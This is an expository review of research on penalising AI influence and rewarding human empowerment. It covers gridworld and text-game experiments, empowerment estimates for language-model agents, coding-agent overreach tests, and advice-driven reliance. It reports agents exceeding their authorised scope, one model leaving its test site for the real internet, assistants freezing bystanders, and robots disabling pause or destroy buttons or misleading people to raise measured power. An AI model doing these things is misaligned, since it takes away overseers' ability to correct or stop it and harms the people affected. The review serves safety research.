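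It isn't clear why AUP worked as well as it did. Turner and colleagues suspect that destroying a pattern lowers the attainable utility of most goals, so measuring almost any goal is enough to detect the damage. But in that case, more auxiliary rewards should help, or at least do no harm, and agents with four or eight of them did worse than agents with one. The researchers also wondered whether the penalty was accidentally guiding the agent toward its task, because the penalised agent learned faster than an unpenalised one, which would not normally happen. If so, part of the benefit doesn't come from preserving options.

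The size of the effect varied too. In a separate set of runs on the first task, AUP earned 98% of the unpenalised agent's reward with just over half of its side effects, instead of 28%. The researchers had tuned their settings on this task, and in the main comparison they tested agents on the levels used for training. When every training episode used a new level, AUP still reduced side effects. Raising the final λ from 0.1 to 0.5 made the agent more cautious, and at higher values it stopped moving.

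### How much harm could a teammate do?

The SafeLife score counts damage to green patterns and doesn't record how much the agent could have done. Li and Dennis (2023), in *The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, measured power directly, in teams of agents that share a reward. They define one agent's power over another as the loss it could cause by turning hostile for a single step:

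power of j over i = (i's expected return if j acts as usual) − (i's expected return if j first takes the action that hurts i most)

This is close to the ideal of measuring influence by the worst harm an agent could do, with task reward as the unit.

In Li and Dennis's simplest example, an agent can play X, which earns 3 points unless its opponent attacks and reduces them to 0, or Y, which always earns 2. The opponent has 3 points of power over an agent that plays X and none over an agent that plays Y. With a penalty of λ per point of power, X is worth 3 − 3λ, so the agent plays Y when λ is above one third. It would make the same choice if it expected an attack with probability λ, because X would then earn 3 × (1 − λ) on average. Li and Dennis prove a related result for longer games. This link between λ and the probability of an attack gives the designer some guidance on setting λ, which most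 other penalties lack.

The main experiment is a cooking game. One cook can reach only onions and the other only tomatoes, and each soup needs three of the same ingredient. The cooks share a pot nearby, and each has a private pot further away. They make nine soups if one of them uses the shared pot and eight if both use their private pots. But the other cook can spoil a soup in the shared pot by adding one wrong ingredient, which nobody can remove.

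With λ at 0.25, the penalty reduced the task reward by 10%, from 104.9 to 94.4. Each cook's power over the other fell by about 60%, from 217 to 86 in one case and from 204 to 77 in the other. These power figures are sums of the possible loss at every step of an episode.

In a second version, mistakes were far more serious, because the ingredients became chemicals and mixing them caused an explosion that subtracted 100,000 points. With λ at 0.0001, the penalty again reduced the task reward by about 10%, and it cut each partner's average power from more than 100,000 to less than 140. The researchers also tried a simpler method, making a teammate act hostilely at random during training. With a probability of one in 10,000, hostile actions were too rare to learn from reliably, and the total power hardly changed.

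This is good evidence that a penalty on power can make a team safer with only a modest loss of performance, at least in a kitchen where a safe alternative exists. But the penalty applies to the agent exposed to harm, which responds by relying less on its teammate. If the teammate were a person with an off switch, the same penalty would give the agent a reason to make itself harder to switch off. An influence penalty would have to apply to the agent that holds the power. The method also needs a simulator that researchers can rewind to try out the hostile action, and it considers only one hostile step at a time.

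### Power in text games

MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark that Alexander Pan and colleagues released in 2023, contains 134 text adventure games. The player reads a scene and picks from a list of actions. Labels on the scenes record four kinds of power: physical energy, money, influence on other characters' well-being and social influence. An agent's power score is the sum of these amounts over every scene it passes through. The score depends on what happens in the story, so computing it doesn't require working out what the agent could do next.

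*Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of reducing power and other harms in ten of the games. Points are given as a percentage of the total available, and an agent that chooses at random has a power score of 100.

| Agent | Points | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Random choices | 12.0 | 100 |
| Trained for points | 29.7 | 164 |
| Trained for points with a penalty on harm | 27.7 | 106 |
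| Trained for points, then partly steered | 15.6 | 96 |
| Trained for points, then fully steered | 11.9 | 88 |

The agent trained only for points gained far more power than the random one, although it wasn't rewarded for power itself. Pan and colleagues designed the penalised agent, which used a classifier to predict whether each action was immoral, hurt other characters or sought power, and lowered the value of such actions during training. It scored only 7% fewer points than the agent trained only for points, and gained almost none of the extra power. The penalty covered all three kinds of harm, so the result doesn't show how well a penalty on power alone would work.

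Mujtaba and colleagues instead steered an agent that had already finished training. They trained a classifier to recognise a particular harm and mixed its output with the agent's own when selecting actions. An equal mixture reduced power a little further than the penalty had, but lowered the agent's score by almost half. Under full steering, the classifier alone determines the actions, so the agent unsurprisingly scored about as many points as a random one.

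The penalty probably reduced the agent's score less than steering did because the agent could learn another way to get points during training. Steering changes one choice at a time and leaves the agent without a plan for what comes next, but developers can adjust it without retraining the agent.

When agents sought less power or killed less, they tended to deceive and spy more. Mujtaba and colleagues think this reflects how the games are written, since the alternative to killing a guard is often to lie to him. A real agent that has to avoid open uses of power might face similar choices.

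### Estimating a language model's empowerment

Agents built on language models read and write text, and the same situation can appear in countless wordings. Counting states doesn't work, because each new sentence looks like a new state. Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, developed a method called EELMA to deal with this. It estimates effective empowerment from records of what an agent did:

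1. A text encoder turns each observation and action into a list of numbers, so that two descriptions of the same situation come out alike.
2. The method takes a later observation from the same record, a random number of steps ahead, and mixes it with observations from other records.
3. One network learns to pick out the true later observation from the present one alone. A second network also receives the agent's action.
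4. The estimate is the average difference between the two networks' scores for the true observation.

If the action makes no difference to what follows, the second network has no advantage and the estimate is close to zero.

Song and colleagues checked EELMA on a text version of a gridworld and on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves disks between rods. Its estimates for individual states had correlations of 0.80 to 0.94 with directly calculated values. EELMA was less reliable when the wording varied. It coped well in one test, but in another, on the Tower of Hanoi, its estimates averaged only 0.025 bits when the true figure was 0.295. A penalty based on that estimate would miss most of the agent's influence.

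The researchers mainly wanted to know whether empowerment could measure general ability without a list of tasks. In the text games, agents with more empowerment usually earned more reward. Telling an agent to reason step by step before acting raised its empowerment in the gridworld from 0.01 to 0.19 bits, and letting it remember earlier steps also raised it.

They then tested four models from 2024 and 2025 on WebArena, a set of imitation websites. Empowerment rose with task reward in three of the four domains, with correlations of 0.83 to 0.94, but each of these rests on only four models. When the researchers pooled all the results, the correlation was 0.39. The exceptions show what the measure leaves out:

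- In an online shop, success depended on reasoning about prices, and more empowerment didn't help.
- On an imitation of Reddit, one model left the test site for the real internet in about 40% of its runs. This raised its empowerment but not its score.
- In a customer-service test where every model failed more than 90% of the tasks, the weaker models made many different invalid requests and got many different error messages. The estimate counted this variety as influence.

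The second exception would be useful to someone trying to limit influence, because a model that leaves its test site has gained access to more of the world, but the third would be a false alarm.

In the most relevant experiment, Song and colleagues removed the automatic login from a shop's administration site, so the agent had to find a username and password on another page and type them in. GPT-4o with a short memory managed this in 137 of 182 attempts. Typing valid login details had an average empowerment of 0.268 bits, compared with −0.094 for invalid ones. (True empowerment can't be negative, so the second figure is an estimation error.) The difference was clearest for the password and was not statistically significant for the username alone.

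The method therefore picked out a step that gave the agent more control, although nobody had labelled that step. Song and colleagues suggest using the method to monitor agents for such steps. A penalty based on it would have the usual problem of discouraging steps the agent needs to do its job, in this case logging in. Song and colleagues also suggest training language models to *increase* their empowerment, as earlier researchers did with agents in settings without language, such as gridworlds.

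### Do language models avoid side effects without a penalty?

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, turned the AI safety gridworlds into text and tested four language models on them. They gave the models the available actions but not the goal. In the crate level, every model's hidden score, which reflects irreversible side effects, was 6 to 10 points lower than the score shown to the model, out of a maximum of about 45. The models often finished the level but sometimes caused damage in doing so.

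A good score could also be misleading. One model did very well on a level that tests whether an agent avoids being interrupted, but its written reasoning showed that it had mistaken the interruption square for an object to collect and walked into it.

Çağatan and Zhao also used reinforcement learning to train smaller models on four other levels. In the two where the visible reward differed from the intended goal, training raised the visible score much more than the hidden one. They didn't train any model on the crate level or try an impact penalty.

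### Access limits and written rules

Developers mostly limit today's agents in two simpler ways. One is to restrict access. An agent without the password to a database can't delete its contents, whatever its goal and however badly it errs. This has the effect an influence penalty is meant to have and requires no estimate of empowerment, but a person has to decide in advance what access the agent will need.

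The other approach is to write rules. Under Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, its Claude models should not seek or keep power in unauthorised ways. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec rules out gathering computing power, credentials or other resources as a goal in itself. Developers can train a model to follow such rules, but this differs from subtracting a measured amount of influence from its reward.

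*Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) tests whether coding agents do things that nobody authorised while working on harmless tasks. It notes that these agents can often run commands, edit files and use the network on a developer's own machine, while users rarely list what is off limits. The test covered 500 scenarios and about 7,500 runs, according to a survey, *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026). Agents that proceed on their own exceeded their scope much more often than one that stops to ask. For Claude Code, the rate was 0.0% when the prompt stated what the agent was allowed to do and 17.1% without that statement.

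According to the survey, the agent may be responding to the sentence about scope instead of working out the limits from the task. Some of the increase could also come from ambiguity, since people disagree about what an unstated limit is. Either way, writing the limit down had a large effect, but this depends on someone remembering to do it.

*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) found that coding agents often change more than the user asked for and act before reading the files their work depends on. The pattern of failures depended more on the tools than on the underlying model. Combining permission rules with purpose-built tools cut this misbehaviour by up to 52% without reducing task performance.

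These evaluations mostly measure what an agent has changed. For example, the criteria in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) rate an unrequested edit as less serious if the agent discloses it and the user can easily undo it, and more serious if it deletes data without a backup. An agent that quietly kept a password it no longer needed might change nothing but would still have gained influence.

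### The missing experiments

The case for an influence penalty depends on the possibility that something goes wrong after training. AUP's tests in gridworlds and SafeLife measured only the damage agents did while following their trained behaviour. Li and Dennis measured how much harm a hostile step would do, but they penalised the potential victim. A direct test would train three agents on the same task, one with no penalty, one with a change penalty and one with an influence penalty. It would then interrupt each agent with random actions or a new goal and compare the damage.

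None of these experiments let an agent build a subagent either, so they provide no evidence on how often a trained agent would find that loophole.

Researchers could adapt the login experiment to language models fairly easily. The administrator's password would be available in every task, but only half the tasks would require it. They could then train a model with a penalty on its estimated empowerment and test whether it uses the password when a task requires it and not otherwise.

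## Is it better to protect people's power than to reduce the machine's?

An influence penalty protects people indirectly, by limiting the machine that might harm them. A designer could instead measure people's power, and either reward the machine for what people can do or penalise it for reducing their power. Such a penalty would apply to a robot that changes the code on someone's front door. AUP hardly penalises that robot, because the robot can still open the door.

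### A robot with the only key

Suppose a person is locked in the four-cell room of the sixteen-cell house from earlier, and the only key is in the hall. If we measure the person's power by the number of cells they can reach, they have 2 bits now and would have 4 bits with the door open. A robot can carry the key to the door in three steps. While it holds the key, it controls whether the door is locked, which gives it 1 bit of influence if we count only the lock.

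With an influence penalty of 0.1 points per bit and no other reward, the robot would lose 0.3 points by fetching the key, so it leaves the key in the hall. With a reward of 0.1 points per step for each bit of the person's power, it would gain 4 extra points over the next twenty steps by opening the door, so it fetches the key. A penalty for *reducing* the person's power would stop the robot from locking anyone in but give it no reason to let anyone out.

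In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) trained a robot on a very similar problem. A person wanted to reach a square behind a locked door. The robot didn't know which square, and its reward depended only on how many squares the person could reach and how reliably. In all five training runs, it fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way.

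The two aims can also conflict in the other direction. Suppose the robot opens the door but keeps the key. The person's power is 4 bits as long as the robot leaves the door alone, so a reward for that power is the same whether the robot keeps the key or hands it over. An influence penalty takes 0.1 points from the robot at every step until it gives up the key. If a fault later makes the robot lock doors, the person is safe only if the robot no longer has the key.

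### Rewarding an assistant for a person's influence

Several researchers have measured a person's power by their empowerment. In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024) trained assistants to raise a person's effective empowerment, which depends on what the person actually does. Assistants are usually designed to infer what a person wants from their behaviour instead, but people act inconsistently and change their minds, and a small error in the inferred goal can make an assistant harmful.

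Their method, called ESR, estimates the person's influence much as EELMA does for language models, by comparing two networks that score how likely a later state is. Both networks receive the assistant's action, but only one receives the person's. The assistant's reward is the difference between the two scores.

They tested ESR in Overcooked, a two-player cooking game, where the assistant worked with a program trained to imitate human players. The table gives the average scores in three kitchens. AvE is an earlier method that estimates a person's empowerment from how widely their final positions vary when they move at random.

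| Kitchen | ESR | Inferring the person's reward | AvE | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

In tests without real people, ESR beat the random assistant by 21% to 40%, while the other methods did about as well as the random assistant or much worse. So an assistant can be useful without knowing what its partner wants, at least in a game where nearly everything the partner does contributes to the same job.

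Myers and colleagues also offer a theorem that connects empowerment to what people want:

average reward ≥ (e / β) · √(effective empowerment)

Here e is about 2.718, and β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. The average covers all the goals the person might have, and empowerment is in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits). The theorem has four assumptions:

- The person chooses each action with a probability proportional to e raised to the power of β times its value, and those values take the assistant's behaviour into account.
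- The person's reward function is random, and no state is more likely to be valuable than any other.
- The person can eventually reach every state.
- The discount factor γ is close to 1, so the horizon is long.

If β is 5 and the effective empowerment is 1 nat, the person's average reward is at least 0.54 out of a maximum of 1. If β is 20, the guaranteed minimum falls to 0.14, so the guarantee is weaker for people who choose better.

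The proof uses the third assumption to conclude that the distant future doesn't depend on where the person starts. The assumption therefore rules out permanent damage, which makes it awkward for anyone worried about side effects.

One step of the proof also seems to be wrong. It puts an upper limit of (β/e × the value a person expects)² on the information their choice carries about what they want. Suppose a person has two options, one worth 1 and the other worth 0, and is equally likely to prefer either. With β at 1, they pick the better one 73% of the time. Their choice then carries 0.111 nats of information, which exceeds the supposed limit of 0.072. A valid limit for a single choice is β times the value gained over choosing at random, or 0.231 here. High empowerment therefore still implies some benefit to the person, but the guarantee is smaller.

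Even a correct theorem would cover only the average over all goals. Myers and colleagues give the example of a couple who want a child. Parents have fewer options for their holidays, so an assistant that maximises the couple's options might discourage them from having a child. The researchers also warn that designers have to choose whose empowerment to maximise, and that minimising empowerment instead would produce a tool for holding back political opponents.

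### The person next to the user

An assistant that widens one person's options may narrow someone else's. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2026), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, studied this in small gridworlds with three agents. A user and a bystander each walk toward goals that reappear elsewhere once they reach them. Boxes block their way, and an assistant that works only for the user can move the boxes. The bystander's loss is

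loss = (bystander's empowerment with a reference assistant) − (bystander's empowerment with the trained assistant)

Both terms are discounted sums of effective empowerment over an episode, and the reference assistant acts at random. The bystander counts as disempowered if the loss is positive.

The experiment used 100 generated layouts for each of four levels of ability. The assistants were trained with two rewards, the user's empowerment and progress toward the user's apparent goal. The table shows how often the bystander lost empowerment.

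| What the assistant can do | Rewarded for the user's empowerment | Rewarded for the user's inferred goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The assistants did this in several ways. One pushed boxes it couldn't pull back toward the bystander's goal, and stood on the goal for the rest of the episode. Another left a bystander boxed into a corner because freeing them didn't help the user. Assistants that could freeze the bystander for three steps often did so whenever the bystander moved near the user.

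The 96% rate is striking, but rates between 43% and 61% are weak evidence of harm. If an assistant affected the bystander no more than a random one does, chance alone would make the loss positive in about half of the layouts. A random assistant is also an easier baseline to beat in the last row, because it can freeze people there and will sometimes do so at random.

Yang and colleagues estimate empowerment by letting the bystander take one chosen action and then having everyone, including the assistant, move at random for two more steps. The estimate therefore reflects the position the assistant has put the bystander in but not what the assistant plans to do next.

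The researchers tried the obvious remedy, rewarding the assistant for both people's empowerment with equal weights, in 110 new layouts. In 106 of them, an assistant that served only the user disempowered the bystander. The joint reward raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 and made no significant difference in the rest. The bystander also reached more goals, but the user reached fewer. No weighting is obviously correct, and with many bystanders the assistant would need to know what actions each can take.

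### Counting the goals a person could attain

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, replace empowerment with a measure that refers to goals and includes everyone affected. A goal is any set of states that a person might want the world to be in. The first step is to estimate how well person h could attain goal g from state s:

C_h(s, g) = the chance that h attains g if h tries, discounted by γ_h for each step it takes

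The estimate uses a model of how people actually behave, including their mistakes, where POWER assumes perfect play. *Individual power* then combines all the goals:

I_h(s) = log₂ Σ C_h(s, g)^ζ

The sum runs over every possible goal, whether or not the person has it. The exponent ζ (zeta) is greater than 1, and the authors suggest 2. They derive the formula from several axioms, of which these are the main ones:

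- Renaming the goals makes no difference, and neither does adding a goal that the person can't attain.
- Power increases when a person becomes better at a goal they can already attain fairly well and equally worse at one they find harder.
- If every goal becomes less attainable by the same factor, the ranking of situations stays the same.
- When two situations don't affect each other, a person's power in both together is the sum of their power in each.

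The second axiom makes power depend on how reliably a person can get an outcome. Someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has an individual power of log₂ (1 + 1) = 1 bit. If they can instead choose between two coin tosses, with four different prizes in all, they can get any given prize with a probability of one half. With ζ at 2, the sum is 4 × 0.5² = 1, so their power is log₂ 1 = 0 bits. Their empowerment is 1 bit in both cases, because the prize always identifies the toss they chose.

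To combine people, Heitzig and Potham use

P(s) = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ · I_h(s))

The sum runs over people, and ξ (xi) sets how much inequality matters. With ξ at 1, two people with 2 bits each give a total of 1 bit, while one with 3 bits and another with 1 bit give only 0.68, so the robot would prefer to divide power equally. A further formula adds up P over future steps in a way that also discourages uneven or risky futures. The robot is more likely to take actions that score higher on this formula.

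The formula is meant to protect a person's last choice. With ξ at 1, taking one person from 1 bit to 0 is never worthwhile if only one other person gains, however much they gain, when they also start with 1 bit. It is worthwhile if two others each rise from 1 bit to a little over 2 bits. To rule out the trade when a thousand others could gain, ξ has to be about 10, and for eight billion it has to be about 33. With ξ that high, the total depends almost entirely on whoever has the least power.

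### Confirmation, menus and the destroy button

An agent that maximises this total would behave differently from one that maximises empowerment. For example, it wouldn't offer people as many options as possible, because people make more mistakes when choosing from a long menu. The best number of options is about (e^β_h − 1)/(ζ − 1), where β_h measures how well the person chooses. If β_h is 3 and ζ is 2, that is about 19 options, which give the person 2.40 bits of power. A menu of 100 options gives them only 1.51 bits.

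The agent would also ask people to confirm their commands. Suppose a person gives the wrong command 10% of the time and has a discount factor of 0.99. If the agent obeys immediately, the person reaches their goal with a discounted probability of 0.89. If it asks for confirmation once, this rises to 0.96. Asking a second time lowers it slightly, because people also make mistakes when confirming. Heitzig and Potham expect the agent to make binding promises too, since people can plan better when they know how it will react.

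Some of the other incentives are less welcome. The authors consider a robot that can disable two buttons, one that pauses it and one that destroys it. In most cases it disables the destroy button, because people would permanently lose its help if they pressed it. It usually leaves the pause button working, but not if people are too likely to press it or if its help is worth too much to them. In their 2025 paper, Heitzig and Potham wrote that a robot that thinks it greatly increases people's power might disable the pause button as well.

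AUP penalises gains largely to prevent this behaviour. A reward for people's power gives the robot a reason to disable its switches if it judges, using its own model, that it is useful. The authors also expect that it might gain more power than the people it helps, for instance by making discoveries that only it can understand. It might also mislead people about one another's intentions when false beliefs would help them to cooperate. The authors are unsure whether these effects are undesirable, because the effects occur only when they increase people's measured power. The answer depends on how good the measure is, and the authors call for independent attempts to find faults in the whole approach.

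### A board of switches and a rewired remote

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, including Heitzig, relate individual power to empowerment through *goal revelation*, the amount of information an observer gains about a person's goal by watching what happens. The observer learns a lot if the person attains different outcomes for different goals, and nothing if the outcome is the same whatever the person wants.

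Their main theorem puts four quantities in order:

floor set by individual power ≤ goal revelation ≤ effective empowerment ≤ empowerment

Both kinds of empowerment are the closed-loop versions. The last inequality is the familiar one between what a person does and what they could do. The middle inequality holds because a person's goal can affect the world only through their actions, so the outcome can't carry more information about the goal than it gets from the actions.

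The floor comes from a guessing game. The observer sees which goal the person attained and guesses that they were pursuing it. If people usually attain what they pursue, the guess is usually right, so the outcome must carry information about the goal. With N equally likely goals, no two of which can both come about, the floor is

log₂ N − H(p) − p · log₂ (N − 1), where p = 1 − 2^I_h / N

H(p) is the entropy of an event with probability p, and the floor is zero when p is too high for the guesses to beat chance. Suppose a person has two possible goals and can achieve either one 90% of the time. If ζ is 1, then p is 0.1 and the floor is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits.

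The order doesn't work in reverse, so a high value further up the chain doesn't guarantee a high value lower down. In one example, a person has four possible goals and three steps to act, and the robot chooses what responds to the person's actions. It can connect a board of seven switches unrelated to the goals, or it can open the way to the goals and freeze the switches.

| What responds to the person | Empowerment | Goal revelation | Chance of attaining a goal |
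|---|---|---|---|
| The switches | 9 bits | 0 bits | 0% |
| The way to the goals | 3.70 bits | 2 bits | 100% |

With the board, the person can flip any switch or none at each step. That gives them eight choices at each of three steps, or 9 bits. With the other arrangement, they can reach one of four goals at one of three steps or not at all, which makes 13 possibilities, or about 3.7 bits. A robot rewarded for the person's empowerment would connect the switches and leave the person unable to get anything they want. This is the same problem as with the twenty lamps and the power button, except that it now affects the person the robot is supposed to help.

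Effective empowerment avoids this mistake if the person ignores the switches, because it counts only what their actual behaviour changes. The problem would return if a bored person played with the switches. Myers and colleagues exclude the example from their theorem by assuming that people are equally likely to value any state, including any arrangement of the switches.

The other example is a problem for effective empowerment too. Suppose a remote control has two buttons, each of which produces the outcome on its label 90% of the time and otherwise does nothing useful. Someone then swaps the wiring. A person who keeps pressing the button labelled with what they want now gets the wrong outcome 90% of the time and never gets the right one. An observer who knows about the swap can still infer the goal from the outcome, so goal revelation stays at 0.9 bits. Individual power falls, because the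 chance of attaining either goal has dropped to zero.

A person who noticed the swap would press the other button, and Myers and colleagues assume that people do adapt to the assistant like this. The example therefore matters most when people can't work out what has changed, which may happen with a complicated AI system.

The measures also differ in less contrived cases. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues generated 1,000 simple random environments, each with 50 states and no swapped wiring, in which every outcome was a possible goal. Empowerment averaged 0.585 bits, goal revelation 0.497 and the floor 0.274. In 58% of environments, the same state had the most empowerment and the most goal revelation.

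They suggest one practical use, monitoring how much power the users of a deployed system keep. Suppose its operators track ten possible goals. Users achieve their goal in 80% of sessions, while the average session satisfies two of the ten goals, so a goal picked at random would have a 20% chance. A second version of the floor then gives at least 1.2 bits of goal revelation. The operators would need to know each user's goal and check that the 80% is above chance, because a system that reliably thwarts its users also produces a positive figure. The researchers advise against using the number as a reward, since training on it would corrupt it. They don't claim that any of these measures is a safe objective.

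### An adviser that only talks

A machine can reduce people's power through advice alone. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, analyses an AI that can only send messages. People who receive good advice tend to stop checking it, even though they can always ignore it. In his example, someone asks an assistant for driving directions, and a year later they follow it turn by turn and could no longer find the route alone.

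He calls the share of a person's behaviour that follows the advice ε. After each message it changes to

ε_next = (1 − δ) · ε + η · (1 − ε)

The number η measures how much a message builds reliance, and δ measures how quickly reliance fades. If η is 0.1 for every message and δ is 0.02, a person who starts by ignoring the adviser follows it 60% of the time after ten rounds and 82% after thirty.

An adviser's message can build reliance while recommending exactly what the person would have done anyway. The adviser has then taken no direct action and changed nothing in the world, so a change penalty would be zero. A check on how far each message shifts the person's behaviour would also show no effect. An influence penalty could include the added reliance, but only if the designer counts reliance as influence.

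Oberman measures a person's power by the best result they can *guarantee*, whatever messages the adviser sends. Suppose the right action is worth 1 point per round and the wrong one 0. A person who follows the advice 60% of the time can guarantee only 0.4 points per round, even if the adviser has always recommended the right action. Individual power would be higher here, because it depends on what the adviser is expected to do.

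He then asks when an adviser would build reliance on purpose. If it earns reward for the person's approval in each round, building reliance loses some reward early on and makes up for it only if the relationship lasts long enough. In his worked example, the best strategy includes building reliance when sessions last sixteen rounds, but not when they last fifteen. A safety test with short sessions could therefore miss the behaviour.

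Capping ε also limits how much the person's guarantee can fall. Erasing the adviser's memory often enough removes its reason to build reliance. Neither measure undoes the effects of advice the person has already followed. Testing the adviser's influence only once, before release, protects people much less, because a small influence on each round can add up to a large loss over many rounds.

In this deliberately simple model, a person either obeys the advice or does what they would have done without it. This leaves out the most valuable use of advice, which is to learn from it and make a better plan. The proofs show how influence could grow, but Oberman doesn't measure how quickly it grows with real users.

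### What the designer has to know

An influence penalty requires a model of what the machine could do. A reward based on people's power also requires a list of the people, a set of goals they might have and a model of how they behave. An error in any of these can harm people. In the menu example, a robot that sets β_h to 1 instead of 3 would offer two options instead of 19, because its model has people choosing poorly. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues note that a robot could also exploit any freedom it has to choose the set of goals, and Heitzig and Potham worry that training could produce a convenient but inaccurate model of the world.

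An agent rewarded for protecting people's power protects only the people its reward includes. The bystanders in the gridworlds lost power because the assistant's reward left them out, and Heitzig and Potham expect difficulties in deciding who counts as human in large settings. An influence penalty doesn't require specifying whom to protect. A robot that has left its tank of water outside can't soak a stranger, whether or not its model includes strangers. But the penalty doesn't distinguish between control over a lamp and control over a person.

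If the models are accurate and the machine behaves as planned, protecting people's power is the better aim. It is closer to what people care about, and it lets a robot fetch a key when someone needs to get out. An influence penalty is more useful when the machine may not behave as planned. Individual power is calculated from the robot's expected behaviour, so it doesn't fall when the robot keeps a key it isn't expected to misuse.

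A designer can correct this without penalising all influence. Oberman's analysis measures a person's power by what they can guarantee. On that basis, the person in the house has only 2 bits while the robot keeps the key, because the robot could lock the door at any time. They have 4 bits once the robot hands over the key. This measure would reward the robot for fetching the key and then for giving it up. However, planning for the worst in every case could make a robot useless, because almost any helpful machine could do some harm if it tried.

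Heitzig and Potham suggest a milder correction, in which the robot must assume a small chance that it will start acting at random or even trying to reduce people's power. If that chance is 1% at each step, a robot that keeps the key reduces the person's expected power by at least 0.02 bits. The effect is similar to that of an influence penalty that covers only influence the robot could use against people. Li and Dennis's penalty weight can also be interpreted as the probability of an attack. Heitzig and Potham propose the correction to protect people from failures of the system and to make them less dependent on it, but they haven't tested it.
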